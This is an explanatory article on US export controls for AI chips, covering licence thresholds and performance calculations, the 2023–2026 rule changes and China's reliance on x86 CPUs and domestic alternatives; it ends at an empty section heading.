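# US export controls on advanced chips and China's dependence on American CPUs, GPUs and FPGAs

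## How do American export controls work, and what are CPUs, GPUs and FPGAs?

American export controls on advanced chips require companies to get a licence from the US government before they supply certain processors, chipmaking machines and design software to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules and decides on the licences. Since October 2022 it has concentrated on chips for artificial intelligence (AI). *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing on the latest change by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the controls as widening "in fits and starts".

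The rules affect China heavily because it buys many chips and its own companies make few of them. Glenn Tiffert's *China's Lagging Techno-Nationalism* put the Chinese market at $192.5 billion in 2021, nearly 35 percent of world sales. Companies headquartered in China produced only about 6.6 percent of what the country consumed. These figures cover all chips, including memory and sensors, so they are of little use for judging any one kind of processor. Many of the chips were also exported again inside phones and laptops, since China made 36 percent of the world's electronics.

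### Three processors and one question

Suppose someone types a question to an AI chatbot. The data centre that answers it may use three kinds of processor.

When the user's question arrives over the network, it is handled by a central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose processor found in every laptop and server. The CPU runs the operating system, checks the user's account, turns the text into numbers and queues the request with others. This work involves many decisions in which the next step depends on the last result. CPUs are good at it because each of their cores is fast and flexible.

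The CPU then sends the numbers to a graphics processing unit (GPU). A large AI model does billions of multiplications and additions to produce each word of the answer. Most of these do not depend on each other's results, so a GPU can do many at once on its thousands of small arithmetic units. A CPU could do the same calculations, but far too slowly for a busy service. The arithmetic units sit idle if numbers reach them late, so makers put high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips, right beside the processor. The term "AI chip" covers data-centre GPUs and more specialised designs for the same work, such as the Chinese company Huawei's Ascend line.

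A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) leaves the factory as a grid of logic blocks with no fixed function. The customer loads a file that sets how the blocks connect, and the chip behaves like a custom circuit. Loading a new file changes the circuit. In a data centre, an FPGA might sit on the network card, decrypting and sorting traffic before it reaches the CPU. If the encryption standard changes, the operator can reprogram the chip instead of replacing it.

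For this task, the FPGA is the easiest of the three to do without, and many data centres use a fixed-purpose chip instead. FPGAs matter more in radio equipment, radar and test instruments, where production runs are small or the design may change after sale. The CPU is harder to do without, because a GPU needs one to start it up and send it work.

### Buying a processor and making one

A Chinese company can buy finished CPUs from Intel or AMD, GPUs from Nvidia or AMD, and FPGAs from AMD or Altera. These processors are called American because American companies design them, though the factories that make them are often elsewhere. Tiffert gives the example of Qualcomm, an American company that designs a phone chip, pays the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make it, and sells it to the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi. Industry statistics count that as an American sale.

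The company can also design a processor of its own. It then stops depending on the American seller and starts depending on whoever supplies the means of making a chip. The work goes roughly like this:

1. The designer of a CPU chooses an instruction set, which fixes how software and processor talk to each other. Intel's x86 is the best-known example.
2. The designer licenses ready-made blocks of circuitry (IP cores) from firms such as the British company Arm, to avoid drawing every part from nothing.
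3. Engineers describe the rest of the circuit in code. Electronic design automation (EDA) software turns the code into a layout of up to billions of transistors and checks it for errors. Engineers often load the design onto FPGAs as well, to try it out before anyone pays for manufacture.
4. A foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, prints the layout layer by layer onto a silicon wafer. Its process node, a label in nanometres, tells how advanced the manufacturing is: a smaller number means denser and more efficient chips.
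5. A packaging company, or the foundry itself, cuts up the wafer, tests the chips and mounts them in their housings. An AI chip gets its high-bandwidth memory at this stage.

According to Tiffert, Chinese industry still depended on foreign suppliers for design software, instruction sets and licensed blocks, and its makers of manufacturing equipment trailed the market leaders. A Chinese company that replaces Nvidia's GPUs with AI chips it designs itself and orders from TSMC therefore still depends on a foreign supplier, and American rules apply to both kinds of order.

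### From an order to a licence

Most commercial exports from the United States do not need a licence, according to BIS. The same chip may need a licence for one sale but not another, because the requirement depends on the whole transaction. BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR*, a guide to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), tells exporters to consider what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

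Exporters must first classify their own products using the Commerce Control List, BIS's catalogue of sensitive goods, software and technology. Each entry has a code called an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The main entry for AI chips is 3A090, which covers chips whose measured performance is high enough. Items that are subject to the regulations but fit no entry are classified as EAR99. Exporters may ask BIS for a ruling, and using the wrong code does not excuse them from getting a required licence.

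The exporter then checks the destination. Each entry on the list includes the reasons for control, such as national security, which the exporter looks up in a table of countries. An X in the cell for that reason and country means the sale needs a licence. A few entries specify the destinations directly instead of using the table. China is in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, and the chip rules often refer to that group.

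The exporter then checks the buyer. Companies need a licence to send specified American items to organisations on BIS's Entity List. This check covers even EAR99 goods, so an ordinary office component that most Chinese firms could import freely may need a licence if the buyer is listed. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, then suspended the change from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026, according to a notice in the US government's Federal Register (2025).

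The last check is on how the product will be used. An ordinary product going to an unlisted buyer can still need a licence if the seller knows it will end up in, say, a weapons programme or certain supercomputers.

If any of these checks turns up a licence requirement, the exporter looks for a licence exception, a standing permission that covers the sale. Exceptions rarely help when the obstacle is the buyer or the use. If no exception applies, the exporter requests a licence, and BIS and other agencies review the application under a published policy. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless there is a strong reason to approve, while under case-by-case review they weigh each application individually. The policy also affects whether companies apply. When BIS moved some AI chips to case-by-case review in January 2026, it forecast 100 more applications a year in its *Revision to License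 Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when they have a chance of approval.

### How American law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

The foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to some items made abroad. This matters because TSMC makes many advanced chips in Taiwan, and controls only on goods leaving American ports would miss them. According to BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a foreign-made item is subject to the American regulations if it is the direct product of specified technology or software, or if the plant that made it, or a "major component" of that plant, is itself such a product.

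The definitions are broad. BIS's *Section 734.9 Foreign "Direct Product" Rules (FDPR)* (2024) defines a direct product as the immediate result of using the technology or software. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. A single essential machine based on American technology can therefore be enough to bring a factory's products under the rules, regardless of where the factory is or who owns it.

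This determines only whether the regulations apply. Whether a licence is needed still depends on the classification, destination, buyer and use, as it would for a chip shipped from California.

The rule has several versions, which a Federal Register (2022) notice gathered into a single section of the regulations. Two of them account for most of the restrictions on processors for China, and they define their targets differently.

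The advanced computing version applies based on the type of chip, covering AI chips and computers that contain them. The November 2024 text covered shipments to certain groups of countries, or to Chinese-owned companies anywhere. By April 2026, BIS's text covered such chips "destined to any location worldwide", and Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule kept that worldwide scope.

The Entity List version of the rule applies based on who the customer is. For companies whose listings carry certain footnotes, it covers almost anything a foundry makes with the specified American technology, including basic chips. BIS first created it for Huawei and in 2022 extended it to Chinese organisations that it linked to advanced computing and weapons of mass destruction, according to *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule* by the training company Learn Export Compliance. In December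 2024, BIS added versions that target equipment for making advanced chips.

The rule affects Chinese firms that design chips as much as those that buy them. If a Chinese firm sends its own AI chip design to TSMC, TSMC needs a licence to deliver the chips because it makes them with American equipment. The firm can't avoid this requirement just by describing its chip as less advanced. When a foundry or packaging company exports an advanced logic chip, BIS presumes that it is an AI chip for data centres unless someone rebuts the presumption by an approved route. The November 2026 rule reduced the number of those routes for designers in restricted countries.

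### One order, followed through

A Chinese cloud company's subsidiary in Japan might order Nvidia H200s, a type of GPU that TSMC makes in Taiwan. The chips would ship straight to Japan without entering the United States.

The regulations still apply to the H200, which is classified as 3A090. It is an AI chip designed with American technology and made with American equipment, so the advanced computing version of the foreign direct product rule covers it. Japan is not a problem as a destination, because the licence requirement for AI chips does not apply to Japan as a country.

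Since 17 November 2023, BIS has required a licence for AI chips going to any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in a D:5 country, wherever the company itself is. Exporters came to doubt whether this requirement still applied after BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, folded it into a new worldwide licensing scheme in January 2025 and BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the scheme. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, confirmed that the older requirement had never lapsed. The Japanese subsidiary's supplier therefore needs a licence even if no one in the corporate family is on the Entity List and the chips will only be used to recommend videos.

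Under the review policy that BIS published on 15 January 2026, license applications to supply Chinese-owned companies outside China face a presumption of denial, which means they are likely to be rejected.

The parent company in China had better prospects, because the same policy gave case-by-case review to H200s and comparable or weaker chips exported from the United States to users in China. Among other conditions, the exporter had to certify that American customers would not wait longer for their orders and that shipments to China would not exceed half the number shipped to users in the United States. An independent American laboratory also had to test samples from the shipment in the United States. H200s sent directly from Taiwan to China did not qualify and kept the presumption of denial, so exporters had good reason to route Taiwanese-made chips through the United States.

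The subsidiary might also have rented time on somebody else's H200s. BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export (Wiley Rein, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026), and such rentals were not limited until the data-centre rule of November 2026.

### Why Washington has the controls, and what Beijing objects to

When BIS (2023) revised the October 2022 controls a year later, it restated that their purpose was to restrict exports that would advance China's "military modernization and surveillance efforts". Advanced chips are used for supercomputers and AI models, which BIS argued help in developing weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and high-tech surveillance. BIS said it acted quickly because a six-month delay before the 2022 rule took effect would have let Chinese buyers stock up on parts for supercomputers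 and key equipment for making advanced chips.

Besides their military purpose, the controls are meant to protect American leadership in science and technology. BIS cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which national security requires the country to keep that leadership. But a rule that denies chips to a rival's army can also weaken America's position in the chip business. In comments on the 2022 rule, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, some of them Chinese, would replace American ones. BIS replied that it shared the concern about putting American companies at a disadvantage and meant to keep the controls narrow.

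The two aims help explain how the government could loosen and tighten controls in the same year and justify both as national security. When BIS eased its review in January 2026, it cited the security benefits of American leadership in AI. In November, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) returned to the concern about weapons and added cyber-espionage, theft of algorithms and disinformation. BIS (2026) said in a press release that the rule's immediate purpose was to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on physical shipments.

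China's foreign ministry responded to the October 2022 rule by accusing the United States of abusing export controls to preserve its technological dominance. Tiffert describes a wider resentment behind such complaints. He writes that some in China compare the present restrictions to the foreign aggression the country suffered when it was technologically weak, and speak of American attempts to "strangle" it. The ministry's objection has some basis, because BIS does name technological leadership as a goal. But BIS says the United States needs that leadership for its security, while the ministry treats security as a pretext, and the wording of the rules doesn't settle which is right.

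### Turning points, 2015 to November 2026

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| February 2015 | BIS adds three Chinese supercomputing centres and a defence university to the Entity List |
| May 2019 | BIS adds Huawei to the Entity List |
| May 2020 | BIS creates a foreign direct product rule aimed at Huawei, and widens it in August |
| October 2022 | BIS introduces controls on AI chips, supercomputers and advanced chipmaking for China |
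| November 2023 | BIS begins to require licences for AI chips going to Chinese-owned companies anywhere |
| December 2024 | BIS adds controls on high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment |
| January 2025 | BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| September 2025 | BIS extends Entity List restrictions to affiliates, and suspends the change in November |
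| January 2026 | BIS allows case-by-case review of H200-class exports from the United States to China |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts chips for data centres that serve Chinese companies, and rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule |

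## Which chips need an American export licence for China?

As of December 2026, an AI chip for data centres needs a licence for China if its processing speed exceeds a set limit, or if it exceeds a lower limit on a small enough area of silicon. High-bandwidth memory and the larger FPGAs have separate tests. Ordinary CPUs mostly need no licence unless BIS restricts the buyer or the intended use.

Most of the rules use two measures. Total processing performance (TPP) is the legal measure of a chip's computing power, and performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The thresholds below come from eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the government's online text of the regulations, as it stood on 12 August 2026. BIS amended the list again in November, but its summary of the amendment describes changes to destinations, data centres and foundries, and none to these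 thresholds.

| Entry | What it covers | Threshold | Licence for China? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3A090.a | More powerful AI chips | TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of 5.92 or more | Yes |
| 3A090.b | Less powerful AI chips | TPP of 2,400 to 4,800 with a density of 1.6 to 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of 3.2 to 5.92 | Yes, unless BIS accepts advance notice instead |
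| 3A090.c | High-bandwidth memory | More than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre | Yes, with an exception for some sales |
| 4A090 | Computers and circuit boards | At least one chip inside meets 3A090.a or .b | Yes, with similar exceptions |
| 3A001.a.7 | High-end FPGAs | More than 700 input/output connections; or transceivers that together send 500 gigabits per second or more | Yes |
| 3A991 | Ordinary CPUs and smaller FPGAs | For CPUs, a clock speed above 25 megahertz is enough; for FPGAs, 200 to 700 connections | Only for certain buyers and uses |

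Some products fall under another entry because of a different feature, such as a server's encryption. If they also meet the AI chip thresholds, they keep that entry's number with ".z" added, as in 5A992.z, and the AI chip restrictions apply to them too.

The licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies outside China covers fewer products. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) lists 3A090.a and .b, 4A090.a and .b, and the related .z items. High-bandwidth memory is not on that list because its licence requirement depends on whether it is being shipped to China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

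### CPUs, FPGAs and memory

Almost every CPU on sale falls under 3A991. Current server CPUs run at more than a hundred times the entry's 25-megahertz threshold. But 3A991 controls chips only for anti-terrorism reasons, which create no licence requirement for China. A Chinese bank can therefore buy American server CPUs without an export licence.

Whether a CPU needs a licence depends mostly on who is buying it and why. It needs one if the buyer is on the Entity List, or if the seller knows that it will go into a Chinese supercomputer of the kind BIS restricts. A separate rule on military customers covers microprocessors that perform at least 5 billion calculations per second on numbers of 32 bits or more, a level that modern server CPUs exceed more than a thousandfold.

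Unlisted subsidiaries of listed companies face fewer restrictions for now. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the rule on affiliates suspended until 10 January 2027.

A few CPUs need a licence because of their technical characteristics. Entry 3A001 covers processors that can withstand high doses of radiation. It also covers processors rated for temperatures above 125°C or below −55°C, except those for civilian cars and trains.

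The two tests for FPGAs measure how much data can get in and out of the chip. One multiplies the number of transceivers, the circuits that send and receive data at high speed, by their top speed in one direction. An FPGA with 16 transceivers running at 32 gigabits per second reaches 512 and needs a licence. With 15 it would reach 480, and the entry would not cover it if it also had no more than 700 connections. An FPGA with enough arithmetic units could still need a licence as an AI chip, because 3A090 includes programmable logic among the types of chip it covers.

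Modern high-bandwidth memory easily exceeds the control threshold. A stack running at the full speed of the HBM3 standard moves 819 gigabytes per second through a package of roughly 110 square millimetres, or more than 7 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. BIS added this control in December 2024 in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*. The control applies to memory sold separately. If a company packages the memory with a processor and the resulting product's main function is processing, only the processor's performance determines whether it needs a licence.

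### How to calculate TPP and density

BIS bases its measure on the multiply-and-add step that makes up most of an AI model's calculations:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. The formula doubles this rate because chip makers conventionally count the multiplication and the addition as two operations. Anyone working from a data sheet can therefore multiply the advertised trillions of operations per second by the bit length, which is the number of bits in the larger of the two numbers being multiplied.

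Including the bit length makes different kinds of arithmetic comparable. Chips can usually do 8-bit calculations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, but less precisely. BIS gives the example of a chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. Multiplying the number of trillions by the bit length gives 4,800 in both cases, which is the main threshold.

If the formats give different results, the highest one counts. The TPP of a chip with several processing units is the sum for all of them. Makers' data sheets often advertise a speed for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros. BIS uses the speed without that shortcut, which for Nvidia's AI chips is half the advertised sparse figure.

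Performance density is the TPP divided by the "applicable die area". A die is a single piece of silicon, and a large AI chip may contain several. The area includes only logic dies with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind that foundries use at roughly 16 nanometres and below. A designer therefore can't lower a chip's performance density by adding a die made with older technology.

The density test makes it harder to avoid the controls by selling smaller chips. If Nvidia cut its H200 into quarters, each quarter would have a TPP of about 3,960, below the 4,800 threshold. But each would still fall under 3A090.a, because a quarter of the computing power on a quarter of the area leaves the density unchanged at about 19. The pieces would fall outside 3A090.a only if Nvidia cut the chip into ten, which would bring the TPP of each just below 1,600. The buyer would then have to connect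 ten times as many chips to get the same computing power, and would lose some of it in the connections.

### Six processors against the thresholds

Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Multiplying 312 by 16 gives a TPP of 4,992, as does multiplying its 8-bit speed of 624 trillion by 8. Dividing the TPP by the die area of 826 square millimetres gives a performance density of 6.04. The A100 is just above both thresholds in 3A090.a, by 4 percent on TPP and 2 percent on density.

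The same calculation works for the other chips in the table below. The speeds come from the makers' published specifications, except for the H20's, which come from trade press reports, and the CPU's, which are calculated from its core count and clock speed.

| Processor | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
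| Nvidia A100 (80 GB) | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 2,039 | 3A090.a |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 4,000 | Below 3A090.b |
| Nvidia H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 4,800 | 3A090.a |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307.4 | 20,918 | about 2,400 | about 9 | 6,000 | 3A090.a |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 (gaming) | 330.3 | 5,285 | 609 | 8.7 | 1,008 | 3A090.a |
| AMD EPYC 9654 (server CPU) | 22.7 | 364 | not needed | not needed | 461 | Below 3A090.b |

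The H20 falls just outside 3A090.b. The first test requires a TPP of at least 2,400, and the H20 has 2,368. The second requires a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 3.2. The H20 meets the TPP threshold, but its density is 2.9.

The rules are looser for gaming cards. A chip that its maker neither designs nor markets for data centres is outside 3A090.a and .b if its TPP is below 4,800, whatever its density. The RTX 4090 exceeds that limit, so Nvidia made the RTX 4090 D for the Chinese market, with fewer active processing units and a TPP of about 4,710. Its density is well over 5.92, so a data-centre chip with the same figures would need a licence.

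Gaming chips above the threshold and data-centre chips in 3A090.b can qualify for a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing, which was still listed in August 2026. The seller notifies BIS before the sale, and BIS decides whether it can go ahead without a licence.

The 96-core server CPU in the table reaches less than a quarter of the lowest TPP threshold, 1,600. CPUs with built-in matrix units, which speed up AI calculations, can score higher. Intel advertises 2,048 8-bit operations per core in each clock cycle for the matrix units in its Xeon server CPUs. At that rate, a 56-core Xeon running at 2 gigahertz would have a TPP of about 1,835. Its silicon covers about 1,600 square millimetres, so its density is only a little over 1, too low for 3A090.b at this speed. BIS's examples of AI chips don't include CPUs, but the entry covers any chip with "one or more digital processing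 units". Since the calculation has to use the highest speed theoretically possible, makers of CPUs with matrix units can't assume that a general-purpose chip will stay below the thresholds.

### Why BIS changed the test in 2023

The first version of the test, from October 2022, used the same computing power threshold of 4,800, but a chip needed a licence only if it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. This combination made sense for the largest AI projects, because companies train big models on thousands of chips that constantly send each other intermediate results, and slow links leave the processors idle.

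Nvidia took advantage of the second condition. For Chinese customers it made the A800, which had the same computing power as the A100 but ran its chip-to-chip links at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. It then cut the links on the newer H100 from 900 to 400 to make the H800. The H800 could still reach a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the limit, but needed no licence.

Slower links made it less efficient to train a model across many machines. But engineers can reduce this loss by arranging the work so that chips exchange less data, and a model that runs on a single chip hardly uses the links at all. The 2022 test had left out some of the most powerful AI chips in the world because their links were slow, although link speed mattered for only part of their work.

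BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* replaced the test in October 2023. BIS dropped the condition about links, made a TPP of 4,800 sufficient by itself and added performance density to catch smaller chips. The A800 and H800 then needed licences, like the chips they were based on. BIS also put two Chinese developers of advanced computing chips and their subsidiaries on the Entity List, 13 organisations in all. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, foundries then needed a licence to send these companies the chips they had ordered.

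Nvidia almost certainly designed three new chips around the new thresholds, because each fell slightly below a different one. According to specifications reported in the trade press, the H20 had a TPP slightly below the 2,400 threshold. The smaller L20 had a TPP of about 1,910 and a density of 3.1, just under the limit of 3.2. The L2 was denser, but its TPP of about 1,540 was just under the floor of 1,600.

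This time the buyer gave up more computing power. The A800 had kept all of the A100's, whereas the H20 had about 15 percent of the H100's. The 2023 test limited computing power much better than the first test had, but it didn't measure other important aspects of performance.

### What the present test leaves out

The largest omission is memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read data from its memory. It matters most when a finished model is answering users. A language model produces its answer in tokens, each about the length of a short word, and for every token the chip has to read the model's stored numbers, or weights.

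Suppose a model has 70 billion weights of one byte each, or 70 gigabytes in total. An A100 can read 2,039 gigabytes per second, so it can read the whole model about 29 times per second, which limits it to about 29 tokens per second for a single user. The H20 reads 4,000 gigabytes per second, so its limit is 57 tokens per second, and the H200's limit is 69. The H20 is nearly twice as fast as the A100 at this task and not far behind the H200, although its TPP is less than half the A100's and about a seventh of the H200's.

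The example favours the H20. A busy service handles many users at once, and the chip can read the weights once for all of them, so computing power matters more. It also matters more when the model is processing a long document or being trained. But the chip must keep re-reading each conversation's own stored data, so bandwidth remains valuable even in a busy data centre.

The separate control on high-bandwidth memory, 3A090.c, doesn't cover the 96 gigabytes in an H20 because that memory is packaged with a processor. A Chinese chip designer therefore needed a licence to buy memory stacks for its own products, but under the control list a Chinese cloud company could buy the same kind of memory without one if it came inside an H20.

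3A090 did not require a licence to send the H20 to an ordinary Chinese buyer. In April 2025, however, the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to send China the H20, or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. BIS can impose such a requirement by writing to a single company, without changing the published list. Nvidia disclosed the decision in an investor filing.

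The test also applies to one chip at a time, so it doesn't limit how many chips below the thresholds a company can buy and connect. Because TPP multiplies speed by bit length, it counts a 4-bit operation as a quarter of a 16-bit one, which is a fair measure of the circuitry involved. But if a model works almost as well with 4-bit numbers, a chip that processes them four times as fast as 16-bit numbers can serve far more users with no increase in its TPP.

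Any fixed number would leave some gap for chip designers to use, and a test that combined every relevant quantity would be hard for exporters to apply. Anyone can calculate BIS's measure from a data sheet, but memory bandwidth is usually listed there too, so ease of calculation isn't much of a reason to leave it out. BIS did use memory bandwidth in January 2026, when deciding which chips above the licence thresholds China might be allowed to have.

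### The January 2026 rule

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that his administration would allow sales of the H200 and MI325X to China in exchange for a 25 percent fee to the US government, according to the law firm Pillsbury. BIS carried out the policy in January 2026 by moving to case-by-case review, so both chips still needed a licence.

To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 gigabytes per second. DRAM is the standard type of working memory and includes high-bandwidth memory. The bandwidth limit covers memory both inside and outside the chip's package. If a maker treats some memory traffic as link traffic, it must include that traffic in the figure for links that it reports to BIS. But the rule doesn't limit link speed, the amount of memory or power consumption, although applicants must report all three.

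BIS gave Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualify, and the limits seem to have been set to include the MI325X. Its TPP is 20,918, just under the limit of 21,000, and its memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second is also under the limit. BIS did not explain its choice of numbers, but 21,000 is the first round thousand above the MI325X's TPP, and a limit meant to fit only the H200 could have been 16,000. Nvidia's next-generation B200 exceeds both limits, with a TPP of about 36,000 and a memory bandwidth of about 8,000 gigabytes per second.

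BIS described the rule as covering the H200 "and its equivalents", but the limits allow chips with about a third more computing power than the H200. In principle, Nvidia could have designed a new chip up to those limits, but two other conditions hinder this. BIS wrote in its summary that the chips must already have been commercially available in the United States when it published the rule, and the cap on sales to China depends on how many the maker has sold in the United States.

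That cap is 50 percent. BIS's introduction to the rule states the limit in products shipped, while the regulation itself counts total TPP, but the two give the same result for a single model. If a company had shipped 600,000 H200s to users in the United States since the model's launch, it could send up to 300,000 to China and Macau. A chip like the H20, made only for Chinese customers, would have no American sales and therefore a cap of zero. The cap therefore discourages the kind of special design that weakened the earlier tests. It is less strict for a product that has been on sale for years, because all American shipments since launch count.

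Applicants must certify that they won't delay American customers' orders for any of their advanced chips, including models they aren't selling to China. They must also certify that the Chinese order won't take up foundry capacity that would otherwise produce equally or more advanced chips for users in the United States. The second promise is harder to verify because TSMC can use the same production lines for different customers and products, so the applicant has to show what the foundry would have made without the Chinese order.

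The conditions on customers go beyond the usual checks on who is buying. The applicant must confirm that the chips aren't for military or intelligence purposes, or for work on missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. No military user or company on the Entity List may take part in the sale or get remote access to the chips. The buyer must describe its physical security and how it checks its own customers' identities.

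If the buyer rents out computing power, the applicant must give BIS a list of the intended remote users in China, Belarus, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. The list must also include companies with headquarters or parent companies in those places, wherever they operate. The buyer may not pass on the weights of a model trained on the chips to any user not named in the application unless BIS agrees. It also may not give a barred organisation remote access to an algorithm trained on the chips.

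The American laboratory that tests each shipment picks its own sample from the batch and checks the TPP, memory bandwidth, link speed and amount of memory. It must not have any financial stake in the sale beyond its fee. BIS can withdraw a laboratory's approval at any time, and exporters who use that laboratory must then find another before their applications can get case-by-case review again.

The laboratory can determine whether a chip is an H200, but the exporter relies largely on the buyer's reports to know who logs in to a data centre in China, because that is hard to observe from the United States. BIS wrote that it would routinely check the certifications by any method it considered appropriate, but didn't say how it would check those about a buyer's customers inside China.

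The requirement to ship from the United States may also have a financial purpose. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the government raised tariffs on semiconductors at the same time, using the same performance thresholds. H200s that enter the United States from Taiwan for testing can therefore incur an import duty on the way to China. That would let the government collect money from the sales without charging for the licence itself.

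### Measuring rented computing power

In November 2026 BIS began using TPP to measure whole data centres as well as single chips. According to Morrison Foerster, the new licence requirement applies when a seller knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP in total. Several sites count as one if the operator has linked them to share work. An H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them exceed the limit, as do 574 MI325Xs or 2,404 A100s.

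The requirement covers chips and computers that meet the thresholds in 3A090.a or .b, so it has the same gap as the original test. Because the H20 falls below those thresholds, a data centre abroad could apparently rent any number of H20s to Chinese companies without reaching the 12 million limit.

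## How far do Chinese firms depend on American CPUs?

Intel and AMD still supply most of the CPUs that China buys. *CPU self-sufficiency* (Xie 2026), an analysis for the consultancy Sinolytics, reports that Chinese designs have about 20 percent of the country's CPU market. Their share is much higher in the public sector, where they accounted for 61 percent of desktop PC purchases in 2025.

American export rules only partly explain how far Chinese firms depend on American CPUs, because most Chinese buyers need no licence for an ordinary CPU. Most keep buying from Intel and AMD because their software runs on those companies' chips.

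### Why x86 is hard to leave

An instruction set defines the basic operations a processor can carry out and the pattern of bits for each one. Intel and AMD CPUs use the x86 instruction set, and processors with other instruction sets use different patterns for the same operations. For example, the instruction that ends a subroutine is the single byte C3 on an x86 chip and the 32-bit value D65F03C0 on a 64-bit Arm chip. A finished program consists of thousands or millions of these patterns, so an Arm chip can't directly run a program built for x86.

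Suppose a Chinese hospital keeps its patient records on Intel servers and wants to move to Arm. If the software supplier still has the source code, it can rebuild the records program for Arm. But the hospital also needs Arm versions of the database, the backup software and the software that connects the records to its scanners.

The rebuilt program may also have new faults. On an x86 chip, all the cores see one core's changes to memory in the order that core made them. An Arm chip doesn't guarantee this unless the program includes instructions that enforce the order. A carelessly written program that worked for years on x86 may, on Arm, occasionally read a record that another core has only half updated. Such faults are hard to reproduce, so the supplier has to test the whole system again.

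If nobody has the source code, the hospital can use a translator, which converts x86 instructions as the program runs. The program runs more slowly this way, and the supplier may refuse to support it.

Companies would have to rewrite their x86 software to use even Nvidia's new Arm-based server CPU. Chai Daixuan of the consultancy CIC called the cost of such rewriting "extremely high" in *CPU重回AI算力聚光灯下 本土厂商获"替代窗口"* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper Securities Times. According to the report, x86 chips made up more than 85 percent of the world's PC processors and about 78 percent of its server processors in 2025.

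Large internet companies can switch more easily than a hospital because they write much of their own software and have the source code. Their cloud businesses are harder to move because the customers who rent the servers bring their own x86 programs.

### The Chinese alternatives

Chinese companies are pursuing four routes to replacing American CPUs, and three of them leave the instruction set at least partly under foreign control. All four also depend on largely foreign design software and manufacturing equipment.

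| Route | Main Chinese designers | What remains foreign in the instruction set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Licensed x86 | Hygon, Zhaoxin | The original rights, which Hygon got through AMD and Zhaoxin through VIA Technologies of Taiwan |
| Arm | Phytium, Huawei (Kunpeng) | The instruction set and the licence to use it, both from Arm in Britain |
| Own instruction set | Loongson (LoongArch), Sunway (SW-64) | Nothing, but most of the world's software needs rebuilding or translating |
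| RISC-V | Alibaba, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Shared control of the standard, through an association based in Switzerland |

Chips from Hygon and Zhaoxin are the easiest to switch to because they run existing x86 programs. A bank can replace an Intel server and keep its software. But very few companies have rights to x86, and none of them is Chinese, so Hygon and Zhaoxin cannot count on getting rights to whatever Intel and AMD add to it in future.

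Phytium and Huawei design their own processor cores and license only the Arm instruction set. Arm can't easily take back what they have already licensed, but it can withhold newer products. In December 2022 the Financial Times reported that Arm had decided not to sell its most powerful server cores to Chinese customers because it didn't expect the American and British governments to approve. Huawei and Phytium were less exposed to that decision than companies that had planned to use Arm's finished cores.

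Loongson has gone furthest towards independence. It used an American instruction set, MIPS, until 2021 and then replaced it with its own, LoongArch. No foreign company can revoke Loongson's right to use LoongArch, but Microsoft doesn't make Windows for it. Loongson depends on Linux, on software that translates programs built for other chips, and on persuading software companies to support one more type of chip.

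RISC-V is a free, published standard. A designer who has read the specification can't be cut off from it, although the US government could limit what American companies contribute to later versions. Securities Times reported that Alibaba's research institute released its new top RISC-V CPU design, the XuanTie C950, in March 2026, with more than three times the overall performance of the previous one. Two days later, the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented XiangShan, a RISC-V processor with an open circuit design that several Chinese companies have already used to build chips. RISC-V still has much less server software than x86 or Arm.

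### The refused Xeons and Tianhe-2

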